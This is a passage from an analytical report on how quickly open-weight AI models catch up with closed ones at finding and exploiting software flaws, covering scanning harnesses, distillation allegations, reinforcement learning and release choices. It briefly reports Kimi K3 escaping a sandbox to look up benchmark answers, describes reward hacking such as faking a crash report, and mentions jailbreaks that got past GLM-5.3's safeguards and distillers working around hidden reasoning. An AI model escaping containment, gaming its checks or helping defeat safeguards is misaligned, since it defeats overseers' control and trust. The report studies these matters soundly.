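Using several different models should reduce this correlation. *Mjolnir* (2026), a system that searches security firmware and chip designs for flaws, ran three closed models from Google and Anthropic on the same code. Of the 44 distinct issues they left open after an initial review, 36 were each raised by a single model. Much of that variety came from Gemini 4 Argon, which dismissed fewer of the possible flaws it had flagged. Some of the open issues may not be real flaws.

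False alarms can wipe out the savings altogether. Suppose that one attempt in ten raises a false alarm and a specialist charges $50 to dismiss it. Both figures are invented. The cheap model's cost per success rises from $14 to $264, while the strong model's rises from $25 to $35:

cheap model: ($0.28 + 0.1 × $50) / 0.02 = $264

strong model: ($12.50 + 0.1 × $50) / 0.5 = $35

The cheap model needs many more attempts per success, and each one brings another chance of a false alarm. Crash checks remove most imagined bugs but leave duplicates and harmless crashes, which is why 759 crashes in the CyberGym experiment yielded 9 zero-days. Further automation can do some of the remaining filtering. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, *Mjolnir* reduced an average of 30 candidates per run to about seven that it could demonstrate with a working test. Stricter filtering may discard real flaws, though. Claude Sonnet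 5.5 dismissed 97% of its candidates at the first review, but a dismissed candidate isn't necessarily false.

### Small models and the bugs credited to Mythos Preview

Within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the security company AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small models, most of them open-weight, code containing bugs that Anthropic had showcased. One bug was a 17-year-old overflow in FreeBSD's file-sharing service, similar to the one in PhotoBox, except that it could give a stranger full control of the machine. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler bug in OpenBSD, where only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of errors.

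Fort gave each model the function that contained the bug, explained where its input came from, and in some cases hinted at what to look for. In Anthropic's own search, Mythos Preview had to find the right place in a very large body of code. Fort acknowledged this limitation, calling the scores an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a search of their own. He also gave them no tools and did not ask them to produce a working exploit. *are mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that sceptics widely cited the results as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated.

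A reader suggested testing the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs. Many of these reports were based on an attacker supplying a negative length, although the program stores the length as a type of number that can't be negative. The models had found the bug in every run on the unpatched code, but that result is less impressive given how often they also reported a vulnerability in the repaired code.

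Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the selection of code had mattered. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each bug, eight times per model. None of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, described either bug completely. Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism all eight times, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so six times. Semgrep counted these answers as incomplete because they left out the size of the overflow. Fort would probably have accepted many of them, so part of the dispute is about how to grade answers. Under either standard, both open and closed models did worse on whole files.

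Fort then built a scanner that did not need anyone to choose which code to check. In *System Over Model*, he describes a program of about 1,700 lines that has a cheap model summarise every file, look for bugs in it, and then question the findings over several rounds. With this scanner, GPT-OSS-120b found the FreeBSD bug in all three runs on the original file and raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired file. The smaller GPT-OSS-20b found the bug in two of three runs and raised no false alarms about the repaired file, whereas it had raised one every time without the scanner.

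Fort next ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours, and model use for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. With help from AI coding assistants, he examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory error.

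This answers much of the objection about preselected code, at least for simple memory bugs. But the scanner's instructions described the kinds of bug to look for, and the model that scanned the kernel was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 nano. The open-weight models found the 26-year-old bug only when Fort ran them on the file already known to contain it. The $100 also excludes the cost of having people review the findings. Fort expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

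Fort claims less about exploits. The small models could discuss how to attack the FreeBSD bug, but none came up with Mythos Preview's method of splitting the attack across 15 separate requests. Some proposed alternatives, but nobody tested them.

### How much the harness contributes

Fort's slogan was that the advantage lies in the system, not the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested a similar claim with a far weaker model, which has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a C program of about 550 lines. The full system found all nine in about four minutes. Without the hand-built parts, the model caused none of the nine crashes and pointed to only two of the vulnerable lines.

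This result came almost entirely from conventional software, so it does not show that a tiny model can match a large one. Pattern matching and hand-written test inputs accounted for seven of the nine bugs, and another component also found the one bug credited to the model's reading of the code. Riegler and colleagues had also revised the system five times against the same nine bugs, and they say the perfect score means little. Their result is better evidence that repetition has limits, since several copies of the model tried over several rounds and never caused a crash on their own.

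They also raise an objection to their own argument against relying on model restrictions. Building the system took months and a good knowledge of vulnerabilities, so an ordinary attacker without a frontier model would have had nothing useful. They accept this for typical attackers but argue that governments and organised criminals have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody has published it. The second point is persuasive for general tools such as Fort's scanner, which is free to download, but weaker for a system fitted closely to one target. They offer no evidence about how many criminal groups could build a harness themselves.

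Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a program that searches automatically for better harnesses. With an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a major browser, two of them critical. The search still required a lot of computing, running on 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours.

In capture-the-flag exercises, the harness has sometimes mattered more than the model. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) reviewed results from Cybench and two older benchmarks and concluded that, on all three, adding a harness improved scores more than moving to the next generation of model did. However, a model without a harness can't run a program or connect to a server, so this comparison largely measures the value of those abilities.

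Swapping one working harness for another has less predictable effects. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of general AI agents in which the choice of harness changed a single model's score by up to 28 percentage points, and another in which it reversed the ranking of models. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which repeated runs of the same harness to measure random variation, found that no harness was consistently best across seven models on programming tasks, and that a harness that helped one model could hurt another. A similar mismatch had reduced GLM-5.3's performance on ExploitBench until Japan's AI Safety Institute changed the harness settings.

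People who use closed models can also improve their harnesses and pay for more attempts, so these methods shorten the lag only if open-weight models gain more from them. On Cybench, open-weight models did gain more, because GPT-5.5 had already solved most of what it could at the lower spending limit. On the harder ExploitGym tasks, however, extra hours helped the closed models more than they helped GLM-5.3.

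## Distillation of closed models into open-weight ones

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly helps developers who are behind, whereas better harnesses and extra attempts are available to users of every model. The US government and several American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of using distillation on a large scale to keep up. It's hard to say how much it shortens the lag in hacking, because the best closed models refuse many of the requests whose answers would teach another model to hack.

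### How distillation works

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model wants it to get better at repairing memory bugs like the one in PhotoBox. The developer gathers a few thousand prompts, each containing a vulnerable program and a request to fix it, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher reads the code, makes a picture with an overlong caption that crashes PhotoBox, adds the missing length check and runs the program again. The developer records these commands and their results, and keeps only the runs in which the repaired program no longer crashes on the overlong caption and still makes thumbnails. The developer then trains the weaker model, the student, to predict what the teacher wrote at each point.

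Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 1.39 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if the probability is 50%.

Classic distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, uses more information. A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. If the developer can see all the teacher's probabilities, q, the student can learn from the whole list:

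loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher, partway through a repair, is 60% likely to read another file, 30% likely to run the program and 10% likely to edit the code. Classic distillation gives the student all three figures, while the recorded text contains only the action the teacher happened to take. Averaged over enough samples the two losses are equal, but in a long series of commands the same situation rarely comes up twice, so learning from text takes far more data.

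Closed services return text without the full probabilities, which rules out the classic method, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the same point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

Closed developers also hide most of the reasoning their models write before answering. The record of the PhotoBox repair would show the new length check but not the reasoning that led the teacher to the caption. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on, and that distillers obtain the reasoning by working around the service's intended behaviour. The loss is probably smaller for tasks that use tools, because the commands and their results remain visible.

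A student model that only imitates a teacher is also never trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to. *SWE-OPD* (2026) tested an alternative in which the student attempts the task and the teacher gives feedback on what the student wrote. The student was Qwen3.5-9B and the teacher was the larger Qwen3.6-27B, both working on the same 5,000 programming tasks. Imitating the teacher's runs lowered the student's scores on all three coding benchmarks, by 3.1, 1.4 and 2.5 percentage points, while feedback on its own attempts helped. The imitation data included failed and unfinished runs, though, so well-filtered data might have done better.

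Feedback of this kind normally relies on the teacher's probabilities, so it suits open-weight teachers. With a closed teacher, a developer has to use text instead. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, for example, the teacher rewrites the student's failed attempts at web tasks in the student's own style.

### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic made a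 similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

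Lambert guessed the number of tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, a fully open model that he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens of training data that a developer could have produced this way, so the last three amounts are large by comparison. Lambert thought DeepSeek's amount was too small to noticeably affect its next model and probably came from a small team's experiment.

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these claims because Anthropic's account does not include the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the accused developers and wants stricter export controls on chips. Even if the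 account is accurate, its figures measure how much text the developers collected, not how much that text improved their models.

Anthropic's list of the skills targeted in the three February campaigns includes reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision, but not security. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is one way to collect reasoning examples when a model's own reasoning is hidden. It also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

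The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, Asia Times reported. The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable, according to The Next Web. But Kratsios wrote that models distilled this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", even if they look comparable on selected benchmarks.

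Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that on 22 July Kratsios, citing unspecified information, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Lambert thinks that, given this timing, Fable 5 likely had no impact on Kimi K3. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a developer can start collecting a new model's outputs within a day, so Moonshot could have used some of Fable's outputs late in training, but they are unlikely to have shaped most of Kimi K3.

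Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter. After the accusation against Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce replied on behalf of the industry. According to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry says the American claims lack any actual evidence and apply a double standard. It also points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, but this proves little because successful distillation could produce the same interval.

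The ministry adds that many American companies distil Chinese models. One example is Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to use it.

### What students learn in controlled experiments

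The allegations cannot show how much a student model learns from distillation, because nobody outside these companies knows how the models would have performed without Claude's outputs. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly by training open-weight models on a closed model's repairs of security flaws.

To get enough training tasks, Lbath and colleagues had AI agents insert flaws into real C and C++ projects. They kept a flaw only if the altered program still passed its own tests and some input triggered the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met both conditions. Two teacher models, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, then tried to repair the flaws. The researchers trained three sizes of Gemma 4 on the successful runs and tested them on 150 repair tasks from another benchmark, SEC-bench.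 The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Student | Before training | Taught by Gemma 4 31B | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini | Share of the gap to GPT-5.4-mini closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 12% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 5% |

The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 74.0%, solving two more tasks than the largest student. The smaller students improved but stayed far behind. The leading open-weight models are many times larger than Gemma 4 31B, so size probably does not limit them.

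Gemma 4 31B could make much of the gain without a stronger teacher. It improved by 6.7 points when trained on its own successful runs and by 14.7 points when trained on those of GPT-5.4-mini. The closed teacher therefore accounts for at most 8 points, and some of those may come from the larger number of examples, since GPT-5.4-mini supplied about a third more successful runs.

The largest student also outperformed its teacher on some tasks. It solved 87 tasks before training and 109 afterwards. Of those 109, it had already solved 79, about 20 were tasks that it had failed but GPT-5.4-mini could do, and 10 were tasks that neither had solved. Some of those 10 may be luck, because a model's result on a borderline task can change from one run to the next. The student also scored 14.8% on repairs in programming languages absent from the training data, compared with the teacher's 13.0%.

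The student models learned different things, depending on what they had lacked. Before training, the 12B model completed an edit and then tested it on only 20.7% of tasks. Training taught it the habit of testing, raising that share to 82.7%, but its success rate on the tasks where it tested barely changed. The 31B model already tested its work nearly every time, and its success rate on tested repairs rose by 10.1 points.

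These results may not carry over to exploit development, because repairing PhotoBox takes one length check, while exploiting it requires controlling what is written to memory. Experiments with capture-the-flag exercises are closer to hacking. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, as teachers. They solved different exercises, 274 in total between them, and student models of all three sizes did better when trained on output from both. *Cyber-Zero* produced its training data without running any exercises, by turning people's written solutions into simulated sessions. Training on these sessions narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models on several sets of challenges.

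### Whether hacking skill passes from teacher to student

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but never reached arbitrary code execution, the top level of ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this difference. If Moonshot trained the model largely on Claude's answers about programming, general knowledge and tool use, few of those answers would have involved exploits, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Kimi K3 would then have picked up Claude's general ability without its skill at exploitation.

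The filters make exploit transcripts hard to collect. Fable 5, for example, refused every capture-the-flag attempt in the study by Kassianik and colleagues. The Decoder also cites as supporting evidence the fact that evaluators had to switch off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. But this shows only that the transcripts were hard to get, not that Kimi K3 did badly for lack of them.

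A simpler explanation is that Moonshot had almost no model to copy this skill from. For most of Kimi K3's development, hardly any publicly available model could write such exploits, with or without filters. In the spring ExploitBench tests, only GPT-5.5 managed it, on one flaw.

A student model with enough general skill in coding and reasoning might learn to write exploits without seeing examples of them, which the argument also assumes it needs. Anthropic says Mythos Preview gained this ability without being explicitly trained for it. In a field other than security, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on outputs that another model's safeguards allowed closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted one.

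GLM-5.3 is further evidence that closed models' refusals to write exploits may hinder open-weight developers but do not stop them from training models that can. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3, and it achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench. Anthropic's public models were still blocking such work, so Z.ai either found another source of exploit training or did not need one.

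Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.1 is the main example on the other side of the dispute. The day after the White House memorandum, Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum's claim about inferior copies was out of date. He tested models on ten scenarios based on vulnerabilities that he and his colleagues had found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. A model succeeded only if it found and exploited the flaw by itself. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Z.ai had allegedly distilled. Because the vulnerabilities were not public, GLM-5.1 could not have trained on them.

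The same was true of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Its predecessor, Qwen 3.5, had done much worse than its public benchmark scores suggested, so the improvement came within one generation. Lebovic acknowledges that ten scenarios don't represent everything a model can do, and that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1. Z.ai also did less well in AISI's tests, where GLM-5.1's successor only matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and fell behind it on a long network attack.

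If GLM-5.1 was distilled from Opus 4.6, Lebovic's results refute the claim that a distilled model is always worse than its teacher. However, Anthropic did not name Z.ai in its February account. The results are also weak evidence of how much distillation helped. A student cannot surpass its teacher by copying alone, so the further ahead GLM-5.1 was, the more of its skill must have come from elsewhere. The link between distillation and the results is similarly uncertain for Alibaba, because the campaign that Anthropic described began on 22 April, two days before Lebovic published his results for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

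### What restricting distillation could add to the lag

If closed developers could stop all distillation, open-weight developers would have to produce their early training examples some other way. These examples matter most when a model enters a new field and succeeds too rarely to learn from its own attempts. Lambert and Beren (2026, *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*) both say that most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own work. Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, expects that losing access to distillation would not slow Chinese developers much. They could hire Chinese experts to write solutions, as American developers already pay people to do, though this is slower and more expensive than asking Claude.

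Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent developers, which lack the data of large technology companies. Independent developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot make the open-weight models that are best at hacking.

Nobody has measured the setback in months, and Lambert doubts that measuring it would be easy. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some idea of the effect of withholding hacking transcripts. Its weights came out 4.9 months after Mythos 5, and it roughly matched that model on AISI's simulated networks, although the public had never had unfiltered access to Mythos 5. Filtering hacking requests therefore did not keep the lag on those networks above five months. A complete cut-off would also have denied Moonshot the public model's ordinary coding and tool-use answers. Moonshot might then have taken longer to match Mythos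 5, but no published evidence shows how much longer.

Restrictions on closed models cannot recover text developers have already collected or affect weights they have already published. They also cannot stop a developer from training a model with an open-weight teacher, as CTF-Dojo did. But an open-weight teacher can't demonstrate a skill that no open-weight model has yet, so the restrictions should matter most just after closed frontier models improve sharply.

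Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had this effect for two months. The Alibaba campaign ended on 5 June, four days before Fable 5 became public, so it most likely reached only weaker Claude models and not Mythos Preview itself. Even so, Anthropic told the senators that distillation could speed up China's progress towards the capabilities of Mythos Preview. General coding skill copied from the weaker models might have helped with that.

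Rules against distillation are difficult to enforce once a model is on sale. Anthropic looks for suspicious use patterns, shares technical indicators with other companies and has tightened checks on some types of account, but resellers replace the accounts it bans. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would create a public list of distillers and authorise sanctions against them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the government should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, since developers need chips to train on the outputs they collect.

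Partial enforcement may achieve little because the volume of traffic is so large. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of Alibaba's alleged traffic, the remaining 10% would still have been about 29 to 72 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption, more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's dataset.

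## Reinforcement learning, compute and developers' choices about what to release

A developer can also improve a model without a teacher, by training it on its own attempts at tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2, and the new model scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Both use the same base model, the product of the long first stage of training. On the GLM-5.3 download page, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training.

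### Learning from attempts that a computer can check

Suppose a developer gives a model the source code of PhotoBox and asks for a picture file that crashes it. The model makes 16 attempts, and AddressSanitizer detects a crash in two of them. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other 14 earn 0, so the average reward is 0.125. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In simplified form:

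change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the task, yᵢ is what the model wrote in attempt i, rᵢ is the reward, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Each success is weighted by 0.875 and each failure by −0.125. Distillation also makes a text more likely, but a teacher has to write the text first. For reinforcement learning, the developer needs only the task and the check, so the model being trained can go beyond what any existing model can do.

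If all 16 attempts fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16, compared with 81% for a model that succeeds once in ten. A hard task can therefore be useless for training until the model has improved on easier ones, which may partly explain why exploit skill has risen in jumps.

Security tasks suit reinforcement learning because crash detectors and hidden secrets already provide reliable checks that take little compute. Thousands of past bug fixes each supply a vulnerable program and a repaired version for comparison. Building an exploit takes many steps, but a developer can reward partial progress, much as ExploitBench awards flags for gaining control of memory.

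### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Training on long tasks wastes computing power if the whole system has to wait for the slowest attempt. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on Z.ai's February model, describes a system that separates generating attempts from training on them, so neither has to wait for the other. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai trained on attempts one at a time and split the records of long attempts into condensed segments, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

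Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. The company wanted tasks that were "less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work", according to a statement quoted by Constellation Research. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine learning system was training slowly, speed it up, and prove that the results had not become worse. A crash detector can't judge such work, so Z.ai used grader agents. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and accepted the grader's verdicts only if it passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one.

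Weak graders encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In the PhotoBox exercise, a model might print a fake crash report. Z.ai says it worked to prevent this. Constantin reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly in an August test, escaping a sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Accounts differ on how deliberate GLM-5.3's hacking skill was. Z.ai calls it "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as training grew. KrASIA, a news site on Asian technology, notes that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model. But Axios reports that the company specifically trained it on security tasks to improve its ability to find vulnerabilities. These accounts are compatible if Z.ai aimed to improve discovery and the model's exploitation skill grew more than the company had planned for, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity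 Gains* describes.

Moonshot improved Kimi K3 in a similar way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. The new model came out 100 days after Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports both models' results from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, whereas the GLM scores are Z.ai's own.

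| Test | What it measures | Earlier model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command-line tasks | GLM-5.2: 4.6 | GLM-5.3: 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | GLM-5.2: 46.2 | GLM-5.3: 66.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | Kimi K3: 13 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 67 |
| Cyber Index | Security, several tests | Kimi K3: 41 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | Kimi K3: 47 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 52 |
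| CritPt | Physics research problems | Kimi K3: 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 25 |

The largest gains were in long tasks with tools, and the smallest were in knowledge and physics. Finding and exploiting bugs mostly involves long tasks with tools, which suggests that hacking ability won't be slow to spread.

### What holds open-weight developers back

Practice on long tasks uses a lot of computing power. If GLM-5.3 writes 115 tokens per second, the speed Z.ai assumed in its tests, a six-hour attempt can produce about 2.5 million tokens. A round of sixteen attempts at each of 1,000 such tasks would produce about 40 billion. At Z.ai's public price of $4.40 per million output tokens, that round would cost about $175,000, not counting the text the model reads or the training itself. Z.ai presumably pays less than its customers do, and a large company can afford one round. But a training run takes many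 rounds, and developers also pay for experiments that fail.

Developers publish too little for anyone to compare their total computing power. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's announcement omits how much it used. American export rules limit Chinese companies' access to the best Nvidia chips, but Z.ai trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, TechBriefly (2026) reported. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, stricter enforcement might have slowed Moonshot, which later matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks.

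In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert finds it surprising that closed developers' advantage in computing power for training and research has not widened their lead. He still expects them to pull ahead, partly because of customer data. People use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for real work, and the developers could train directly on the feedback. An open-weight developer gets no such data from people who run the model on their own machines. Z.ai can still get some customer data, because it sells coding subscriptions and has its own programming tool.

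Open-weight developers also have to rediscover or wait for methods that closed developers keep secret. Nobody has measured how many months this adds to the lag. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects the advantage to be temporary because "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow".

Money may become a tighter limit. Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers could run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. Investors were still keen on Z.ai in the summer, however, and KrASIA reports that by late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% since its listing in January.

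### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it gave a few security partners access and delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks for safety tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for such a delay.

Z.ai used the time partly to strengthen its safeguards, which included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so the extra work did not add much lasting protection.

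The delay also gave partners time to look for bugs with the model before attackers could, but two weeks is short for this. With Firefox's median patch gap of 19 days, even a bug fixed on the day of the announcement would often still have been on users' machines when the weights came out.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi itself less capable of hacking. It had found that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with more post-training, and traced this to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between the first training on text and post-training. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but those tasks must have rewarded something close to it.

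Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect on its own unpublished test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to run code of its choice despite the usual defences. It has three attempts at each task. Maier gives the results for the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Constantin adds those for the other models:

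| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept (not released) | 90.5% |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved, though the test could also have a multiple of 21 tasks. If it has only 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much through luck.

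Even if the whole difference is real, the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. But allowing three attempts hides some of the effect. If all tasks were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from 54% to 42%, and an attacker would need about 28% more attempts per working exploit, which is a modest increase for a skill that Moonshot had set out to limit.

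The most likely explanation is that general programming practice teaches a model most of what it needs to write an exploit. A model that can debug a large program for hours can already read unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it uses memory and test that theory. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, whose weights still contained whatever it had learned about security. To remove more of this ability, Moonshot would probably have to filter the first stage of training too, or give up some of the coding skill it wants to sell.

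### Restoring the missing skill

Anyone with the weights can try to train the security skill back in. Public benchmarks such as CyberGym provide vulnerable programs and automatic checks to train on. At an 81% success rate, the model would also produce many successful attempts to learn from.

The main obstacle to retraining is size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Training methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need less computing power, but they still require running the whole model. A lone criminal probably can't do this, but a government or a well-funded company could, and if that organization published the retrained model, others could download it.

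If Moonshot shared its test, an outside team could settle the question by retraining the released model on security tasks and comparing it with the 90.5% version. Attackers may not bother to retrain Kimi, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already did slightly better than the released Kimi on Moonshot's test and would be simpler to download. But Kimi scored higher than a V4.1 Flash model on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, 64 to 57, which is another reason not to give much weight to the small differences on Moonshot's test.

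### The case for and against withholding weights

Moonshot says it does not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It considers Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A rule requiring a three-month lag would rarely delay future releases, because AISI's estimate of the lag in mid-2026 was already four to seven months. The rule would start to delay releases if open-weight developers caught up further.

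Developers may also keep weights closed to make money. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. A company that withholds its best model's weights doesn't have to compete with cheaper hosts of the same model. If other leading Chinese developers did the same, the open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese models kept improving.

Z.ai argues for releasing weights because attackers can already study open-source software, so its maintainers need equally open tools, which the company calls "an open shield." It objects to a few closed providers deciding who gets advanced defensive tools, and offers to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its models. Moonshot makes a related point about old code that rarely gets a security review. The volunteers who maintain such code are unlikely to be chosen as launch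 partners.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the attack on its systems supports part of this argument. But GLM-5.2 was weak at writing exploits, and Hugging Face needed a model that would analyse an attack without refusing. Its experience supports releasing open models that can investigate breaches more than it supports releasing the model that is best at writing exploits.

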